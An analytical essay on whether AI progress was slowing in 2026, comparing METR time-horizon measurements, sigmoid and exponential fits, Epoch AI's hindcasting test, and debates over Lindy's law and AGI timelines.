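While OpenAI kept its loss figures private, outsiders had to judge whether AI progress was slowing by looking at what the models could do. The best-known record of model capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures and concluded that growth might already be levelling off. In April, Epoch AI analysed a newer version of the same figures, along with three other measures, and found that progress had sped up.

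### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

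chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*. When a task is exactly that long, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a two-hour horizon then has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only half an hour.

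A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI models usually finish much faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance of solving a particular one can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always solved a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

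*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It extrapolated this trend and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

### METR's figures up to November 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

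| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

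The intervals are wide for the newest models because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling times by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

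By February 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy. METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. Cotra points out in an essay on METR's results that Opus 4.6 could, at least some of the time, solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that take more than eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the task set "nearly saturated". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours on this measure. METR added that model in May, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

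A saturated test can produce a false plateau. Once models solve nearly every problem on it, their scores stop rising however much the models improve, and a sigmoid will fit those scores very well. The test can still show that a model is above some low ceiling, but not how far above.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported results on a new set of tasks, some much longer than earlier ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

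This was near the top of what at least one well-informed forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, expected. In January Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The old seven-month trend implied less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the forecast because growth might have sped up. By March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

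### A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

Kwa and colleagues had considered a sigmoid and set it aside because their version put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried again. They used METR's old horizons for the 15 models it labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

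horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The curve's ceiling is γ, and the curve is halfway to it at the inflection point. Their best fit put that point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they didn't claim a rigorous forecast of their own. They also called continued exponential growth plausible.

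An inflection point in June 2025 implies a low ceiling. On METR's old scale, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The horizon at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling, would therefore be around 100 minutes, and the ceiling would be roughly three and a half hours.

The fit depends heavily on Ge and colleagues' decision to minimise squared errors in minutes instead of in logarithms. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by 100% adds only 29. The shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. A sigmoid with this ceiling and inflection date that passes near the 2025 models gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, less than a fifth of what METR measured. With logarithms, a 20% error would count the same for every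 model.

Of the 15 models, only the five released in 2025 had horizons above 40 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose from 56 to 173 minutes in just under nine months. Plotted in minutes, this rise is close to a straight line that gains 13 minutes a month, which looks like the middle of a sigmoid, but on a log scale it is a doubling every 165 days, faster than METR's long-run trend.

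The data still showed some sign of a slowdown even on a logarithmic scale, with the horizon taking about 247 days to double from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the paper, and METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes on the same older tasks. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 was 137 days. METR published this measurement in December, almost seven weeks before the paper. The estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from under two hours to 21 hours, so it didn't refute the sigmoid. But the paper's conclusion is at least as fragile as the forecast it criticises, because adding one model can reverse it.

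### Multiplying a base model by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. They split a model's ability into two parts, what it can do without reasoning and what its training in reasoning adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling became too expensive, and gains from reasoning then kept total capability growing. Without a third breakthrough, growth ends when reasoning levels off.

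The paper proves that a product of *k* such sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows like e^(*kx*), where *x* is time, before the first inflection point. After that, each sigmoid that levels off removes its share of the growth rate, until nothing is left. With two sigmoids contributing equally, the growth rate roughly halves when the first one levels off. The theorem by itself implies gradual slowing, but METR's doubling times got shorter. The fitted model avoids this conflict because reasoning contributes nothing before September 2024 and then starts contributing suddenly.

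The two-part model puts the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024 and for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The second date is exactly a year later than the single sigmoid's, although both fits use the same 15 AI models. The gap supports the paper's point about fragility, but it also means neither date deserves much confidence.

The premise about base models was partly right, because OpenAI's pre-training loss had stopped improving after GPT-4. But the loss began improving again in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, so base-model progress resumed after Ge and colleagues had treated it as nearly finished.

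### How later models compare with the projections

Ge and colleagues say their two-part projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while METR's keeps climbing. But models seem to have exceeded both projections months earlier. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes, a doubling every seven months reaches about 6.4 hours on 3 July, but Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours in February.

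The comparison is a little unfair because METR had changed its tasks. The next table therefore starts the exponential forecasts from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on the new tasks. For the single sigmoid, the higher figure raises the ceiling by 55%, the same percentage by which the new tasks raised GPT-5's result.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the single sigmoid | 3.5 to 5 hours | 3.5 to 5 hours |
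| Doubling every 196 days | 7 hours | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 8 hours | 37 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9 hours | 92 hours |
| METR's measurement | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about 40 hours |

Even the bottom of the February measurement's interval is above the sigmoid's ceiling, though only just if we use the higher ceiling. The measurement is consistent with all three doubling times. The November measurement, "about a working week", is imprecise and comes from yet another set of tasks, but it is twice what the seven-month trend predicts and many times the ceiling. The 131-day trend comes closest to it.

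Ge and colleagues were right that METR's long-run forecast was fragile, but the forecast turned out to be too low. Their model allows for this, because a new breakthrough would raise the ceiling. But anyone who relies on that exception should say in advance what would count as a breakthrough. Otherwise any result above the ceiling can be called one, and the plateau forecast can't be proven wrong.

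### Why early data cannot separate a sigmoid from an exponential

Suppose a quantity follows a sigmoid with ceiling *c*, so that its level at time *x* is *c*/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Long before the inflection point this is almost the same as the exponential *c*eˣ. Dividing the sigmoid by that exponential gives

1/(1 + eˣ) = 1 − (share of the ceiling reached)

A sigmoid that has reached 10% of its ceiling is therefore exactly 10% below the matching exponential. Its growth rate has also fallen by exactly 10%. If the doubling time was seven months at the start, the numbers are:

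| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time at the current rate | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7.1 months | 46 months |
| 10% | 10% | 7.8 months | 22 months |
| 25% | 25% | 9.3 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months | 0 |

METR's measurements are too imprecise to detect a gap of 10%. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice the estimate, so the result for a single model, even one at the inflection point, could be consistent with the exponential. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which is too wide to reveal a change of 11%. Measuring several models helps, but the benefit is limited because METR tests them all on the same few long tasks.

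The ceiling is even harder to estimate because it equals the present level divided by the gap. If today's horizon is 10% below the exponential, the ceiling is ten times today's horizon. If it is 1% below, the ceiling is a hundred times as high, and if there is no gap, there is no ceiling. An error of a few percent in one measurement can therefore change the forecast from a plateau next year to unlimited growth.

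METR argues against fitting a sigmoid because small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". It also says that it has seen no evidence of slowing. The first point is correct, but it makes the second weak evidence against a ceiling, because a trend at 10% of its ceiling wouldn't visibly slow either. The absence of a slowdown rules out only low ceilings. If the best models are still at more than half the level that the early exponential predicts, the ceiling is more than twice today's horizon. METR's data therefore can't distinguish a ceiling fifty times today's horizon from no ceiling at all.

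In-sample fit, meaning how closely a curve matches the data used to draw it, doesn't help decide between the two readings. An exponential is a sigmoid with an infinitely high ceiling, so a sigmoid fitted to the same points and scored in the same way always does at least as well. A fairer test is hindcasting, which Farmer and Lafond used on technology costs. The forecaster fits both curves to the earlier data and checks which better predicts the later data.

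### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

Epoch AI ran this kind of test in April 2026 on four measures of capability. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The others were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

It compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, which for METR's horizon means a constant doubling time because the data are already logarithms. Two others allowed a break, one by fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the other by letting the line bend at a date estimated from the data. The remaining five were smooth curves that speed up, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

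For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the earliest data, predicted all the later points and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process until there were no points left to predict. For METR's horizon, the first forecasts used only data up to January 2024. The main score was the typical error over the next six months. To see whether a curve had won by luck, the researchers also checked whether another curve would win if they removed each observation in turn, or a tenth of the data at a time in the daily series.

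Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Across all three, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. This held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that kept frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

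Several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because the pair of lines implies one switch to a faster but steady rate, while the hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up and soon become infinite. Both count as acceleration, and the data up to April 2026 didn't clearly favour either.

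Later evidence is mixed. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days it reported in January. That looks more like a steady fast rate than a rising one, although the tasks had changed. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR report which found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Some of the earlier period came before Anthropic had a reasoning model, so part of the speedup could be the switch that Epoch AI had already found.

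A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* found the same rate early in 2026, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on compute. METR's November figures don't show this slowdown yet.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Ge and colleagues | Epoch AI |
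|---|---|---|
| Data | METR's old horizons for 15 models | Four measures, including METR's new horizons |
| Scale for horizons | Minutes, for the single sigmoid | Logarithms |
| Curves that level off | Two | None |
| Test | Fit to the same data | Prediction of later data |

Both teams treat a constant doubling time as the unbroken trend, but they look for breaks in different directions. Ge and colleagues tried curves that level off but none designed to detect a speed-up. None of Epoch AI's curves had a ceiling, though the two that allowed a break could have shown a slowdown. A reader who knew only which curves each team tried could have guessed fairly well what each would find.

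The studies also use different definitions of a slowdown. On a scale of minutes, the trend breaks at the inflection point, when the horizon's monthly gain stops increasing. On a logarithmic scale, it breaks when the doubling time gets longer, which happens earlier on a sigmoid. As in the argument over American productivity, a steady gain of 13 minutes a month counts as a slowdown only on the logarithmic scale.

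Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each step always represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI. Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any of the task's many steps wrong. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% is a gain of half a percentage point, but it doubles the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

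*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the logarithmic scale on 228 tasks and 26 models. For most task lengths, difficulty for AI rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the human time. But it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of this easier range in 2024, which may account for part of that year's speed-up. It can't account for the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes, and from that model to Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

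Epoch AI's test is the stronger of the two because the curves were checked against data not used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in-sample, with more parameters than METR used, and that their errors can't fairly be compared with METR's because the two fits minimised different quantities. Still, Epoch AI's forecasts weren't completely blind, because the researchers chose to separate reasoning models after seeing that those models had done well, much as economists picked 1973 after looking at the productivity figures. Epoch AI also didn't have much more data on METR's measure. In January, METR's new task set covered only 11 models that had advanced the frontier. Results from three other measures help, but many of the same AI models appear in all four, so the measures aren't independent.

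In February 2026, it was reasonable to ask METR for a better reason to exclude a plateau than the absence of visible slowing, but not to treat a plateau as equally likely just because a sigmoid fitted 15 points. By April, people who predicted an imminent plateau in software tasks needed to explain why the curves that best predicted unseen data showed acceleration. They could have used evidence about inputs or reinforcement learning, but another curve fitted to the same time horizons would not have explained it.

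### Mathematics, programming and other work

Epoch AI warned that its finding may not apply to AI in general. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which AI companies have deliberately worked on. A computer can check the answers to these tasks, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up.

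WeirdML, the exception in the study, fits this explanation. A single straight line predicted best there. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on those conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. A steady rate can also be fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into human working time and finds a doubling every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6.

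METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models are behind on such tasks, but METR would need to repeat the tasks on later models to measure how fast models are improving.

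In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the trend itself is slower in real work. Naam compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

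A horizon that is 33 times shorter doesn't by itself show slower growth. On a logarithmic plot, a constant factor of 33 lowers the line without changing its slope, and with a doubling every 3.6 months it amounts to a delay of about eighteen months. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels. The growth from June to October is more relevant evidence for a slower trend, but it covers only four months at one company.

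## The 2026 argument over who must explain themselves about AI progress

METR's figures couldn't rule out a high ceiling on AI progress, which left open what to assume in the meantime. Scott Alexander answered that question in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, "The Sigmoids Won't Save You". He was tired of hearing that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. That claim is true but, like Stein's Law, gives no date for the slowdown.

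Alexander wrote that if someone claims AI will never reach some alarming level, "the burden is on them to explain" either their model of what drives AI progress or, if they have no model and treat AI as a black box, why they don't use Lindy's law. Someone with a model should also say whether it includes obvious inputs such as new data centres and better algorithms, and where other people's models go wrong.

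Alexander thinks a good model is better than Lindy's law. An epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. An engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for anything faster. AI forecasters know what data centres cost, but they don't know why scaling laws hold or whether they will stop.

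For readers who distrust the models, Alexander used the trend's age to estimate how much longer it would last. Most people date the era of scaling from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. Alexander concluded that it should last another seven years on average, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

### Checking the 22%

For a trend of age *t*, the Pareto formula with exponent *a* gives

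chance of ending within two years = 1 − (*t*/(*t* + 2))ᵃ

With *t* = 7 and *a* = 1, this is 2/9, or 22%. An exponent of 1 makes seven years the median remaining life, not the mean. Alexander states the law as an average in one place and a median in another. If seven years is the mean, the exponent is 2. The chance of ending within two years is then 1 − 49/81, or 40%, and the median remaining life is 2.9 years.

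The start date matters even more than the exponent. To reach even odds that the trend will end within two years, a sceptic needs evidence that is more probable if the trend is about to end than if it isn't. The last column of this table shows how many times more probable it must be.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years (*a* = 1) | Ends within two years (*a* = 2) | Evidence needed (*a* = 1) |
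|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 12.5% | 23% | 7 to 1 |
| 2019, era of scaling | 7 years | 22% | 40% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 75% | None |

Alexander calls the choice of 2019 "sort of arbitrary", but his own version of the rule implies a later date. It measures a trend's age from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found that this happened in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Counting from 2024 gives a 50% chance of another change within two years.

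This helps sceptics less than it seems to, because a trend can change by speeding up, as it did in 2024. Someone who forecasts a plateau still needs a reason to expect a slowdown rather than a speed-up.

The start date also has to match the growth rate. Suppose the alarming level is a time horizon of a working year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, so the horizon has to double 5.6 more times. At the average rate since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, that takes three years. A seven-year-old trend has a 70% chance of lasting that long (with *a* = 1). At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it takes 20 months, and a two-year-old trend has a 54% chance of lasting that long. Combining the recent rate with the older trend's age would wrongly give 81%, because the recent rate has held for only two years.

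Even if the trend breaks first, AI could still reach 2,000 hours at a slower pace. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest against people who say "never". A sceptic who says only that the current rate won't last two more years has a fairly light burden of proof, whichever of these start dates is used.

### Whether Lindy's law suits AI

Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. Readers online objected that nobody had shown that the lifetimes of growth trends follow this distribution. The surveys of technology records don't show it either, because they didn't count slowdowns or halts.

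The best reply is Ord's result that a forecaster with little idea of a trend's yearly chance of ending gets close to Lindy's law, even if that chance is constant. But a forecaster who can estimate the chance should use that estimate. A 22% chance of ending within two years is about 12% a year. Someone who thinks heavily funded technologies stall in only 5% of years should forecast 10% over two years, and someone who thinks they stall in 30% of years should forecast 51%. Arguing about the yearly chance would be more useful than arguing about whether Lindy's law applies to AI progress.

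Caves's objection that people can usually identify a time scale also applies here. If the cost of training triples every year, it will exceed world economic output around 2037, but Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 39% chance of lasting that long. Better algorithms might sustain some progress after spending levels off, but 39% seems much too high a chance that progress will continue at the same rate.

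Alexander answers that anyone who raises this point has accepted the first option and is now offering a model. He also reports that the people who build such models expect companies to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, so the models and Lindy's law roughly agree about the near future. That is a good reply for the next two or three years, but it doesn't justify using Lindy's law to forecast the late 2030s, because by then the limits on money and power matter more than the age of the trend.

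A third objection is about Alexander's evidence, a "hall of fame" of forecasts that a trend was about to level off. He ranks the United Nations third, for repeatedly projecting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. He ranks the International Energy Agency's solar projections second and the University of Pennsylvania sigmoid first.

All three are on the list because they were wrong. Someone could just as easily list forecasts that extended a trend too far, starting with Intel's 10 GHz processors. Alexander can reply that he needs only a few examples to show that a trend that must eventually level off may not do so when an analyst expects. That is enough for his main point, but the list doesn't show how often forecasts of levelling off come too early.

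A fairer test would score everyone's forecasts over the same period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. This is evidence that people have recently expected too little progress. But it covers only one field over eighteen months, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic if progress had stalled.

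### Lindy's law and new paradigms

Some sceptics agree that today's language models will keep improving but say they can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They think AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. Alexander replied later in May, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that needing a new paradigm doesn't imply that AGI is far away.

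The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old. By Lindy's law, the median wait for something equally revolutionary is another nine years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so the median wait for a breakthrough on that scale is another sixteen years. The chance that a wait that has already lasted *t* years ends within *s* more is *s*/(*t* + *s*), which reaches 25% when *s* = *t*/3. This takes three years for a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer and a little over five for one on the scale of deep learning. So a sceptic who accepts this reasoning should still see a 25% chance that the missing paradigm arrives by about 2030.

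Alexander expects a new paradigm to spread fast. Researchers needed five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but they spent most of that time scaling up, and companies now have the computers to do that. He also thinks the laboratories have little reason to try risky alternatives while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months testing existing proposals and then carry on as before.

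The arithmetic is right, but the method uses only the time since the last landmark and discards the gaps between earlier ones. Alexander lists six landmarks. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, and the transformer came seven years after that. A forecaster who has those gaps should use them, even though they support different forecasts. The 25% is also the chance of some breakthrough of the right size. If only half of such breakthroughs would supply what language models lack, the chance of getting the right one is roughly half as large.

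Alexander replies that Lindy's law is too pessimistic because there are far more AI researchers now. The additional researchers could offset both problems, though nobody knows by how much.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers took Alexander's first option and offered a mechanism. One cited an argument that systems which begin by imitating human text can't become continual learners, which keep learning from experience after release. Another reader answered that companies already train their models in ways besides imitation. They also replace their best models every few months, so they have had little reason to build one that keeps learning. This is the kind of exchange Alexander asked for. If a company tried hard to build a continual learner from a language model and failed, that would be evidence for the sceptic, and the age of the trend would hardly matter.

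### What people with short timelines have to explain

People who expect AGI within a few years face the opposite demand. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates Abram Demski, who gave about a 50% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2029. Tsvi objects that people with short timelines see AI doing more and more tasks and infer that it will soon do truly creative ones. Tsvi asks, "What justifies this induction?" and rules out "obviously" as an answer.

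One participant in the online argument that the forecaster of 1995 comes from gave a numerical example of this demand. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AGI is more than fifteen years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it is less than ten years away. Both forecasts are about the same date. The odds against AGI by that date have fallen from 4:1 to 1:1, so the person should be able to name new evidence that is at least four times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't.

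Four to one is a modest requirement. Someone who moved from 2% to 50% would need evidence 49 times as probable if AGI is near as if it is not. It seems fairer to ask how far someone's estimate moved, and on what evidence, than to ask them to prove that AGI is near.

Demski first answered that GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be odd if progress stopped at the human level. Tsvi replied that these models learn from text that people wrote, which is a good reason to expect progress to stop near that level. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as stated.

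The second answer was better. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. In 2022 OpenAI began training models on human judgements of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it began training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised the limit further. Demski took these changes as evidence that companies can find a new method when the old one stops producing improvement.

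Demski also argued that language models need to acquire only the human abilities that speed up AI research, because faster research could supply the rest. Companies can also try repeatedly, since a failed attempt to improve a model usually wastes only time and money.

Tsvi thinks that a powerful mind requires many ideas about how to learn, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them. As evidence, Tsvi pointed to the huge amounts of data that models need and their poor results on new problems. Demski agreed at the time that models made basic errors when asked to prove new theorems. Since then AI has solved open problems in mathematics, so that example no longer supports Tsvi. But computers can check work in mathematics, and Tsvi's question is still a good one about research where they can't.

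### An itemised answer

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its reasons whenever it changes its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

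One reason was new data, including METR's revised tasks and the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Another was that Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The last change has the weakest support. Going from a one-year time horizon to a three-year one takes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months at those two rates. If the trend is a plain exponential, between a third and a half of the shift came from a judgement about what an automated coder needs, which can't be checked against METR's measurements. The group acknowledged this problem in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether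 any finite one would be. The group switched to a method it preferred, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers.

The largest change came in November, after METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold speed-up it had found at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human researchers working without AI, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

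This meets Tsvi's demand, since a reader can see the evidence and argue about its strength. But METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and applying the same 80% to both ends gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times. The 80% share attributed to AI is also a guess. The result is surprising enough to justify a large update, but it seems a narrow basis for confidence about one particular year.

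The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Honest forecasters revise in both directions when the evidence is noisy, but these revisions also suggest that the dates could move again in the next few months.

### Broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord argued that neither side should be confident, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to settle on a narrow range of years. Many of those people also give broad forecasts. At the time, for example, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at almost all intellectual work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point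 after 2050.

Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that at least doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave the same median but couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

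On this view, anyone with a narrow forecast bears the burden of proof, whether they expect AGI in 2028 or only after 2060, but the burden is heavier for some dates than for others. Ord's interval leaves a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. To reach even odds, someone who starts from his forecast needs evidence that is nine times as likely if transformative AI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. The AI Futures group's November evidence might be that strong for automating AI research, but Ord's definition of transformative AI requires much more than automating AI research.

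Disagreement among experts justifies a broad forecast only while they have similar evidence. If one group has studied new data that another hasn't, averaging their forecasts gives too much weight to the group that hasn't seen the data. In November this was a reason to look at METR's estimate before using the broad default, though probably not to abandon that default.

### Starting probabilities for transformative AI

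Sceptics often feel that a forecast of transformative AI this century is wild enough to need extraordinary evidence. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, examined this reaction by asking which base rate could justify it.

One candidate uses only how long people have tried to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they haven't succeeded. An Open Philanthropy report on this approach gave the probabilities in the second column below. Karnofsky's probabilities, in the third column, were for transformative AI, a slightly different target. The last column shows how strong the evidence must be to move from the report's probabilities to Karnofsky's.

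| By | Time and effort alone | Karnofsky | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | Over 10% | At least 1.3 to 1 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 to 1 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | About 8 to 1 |

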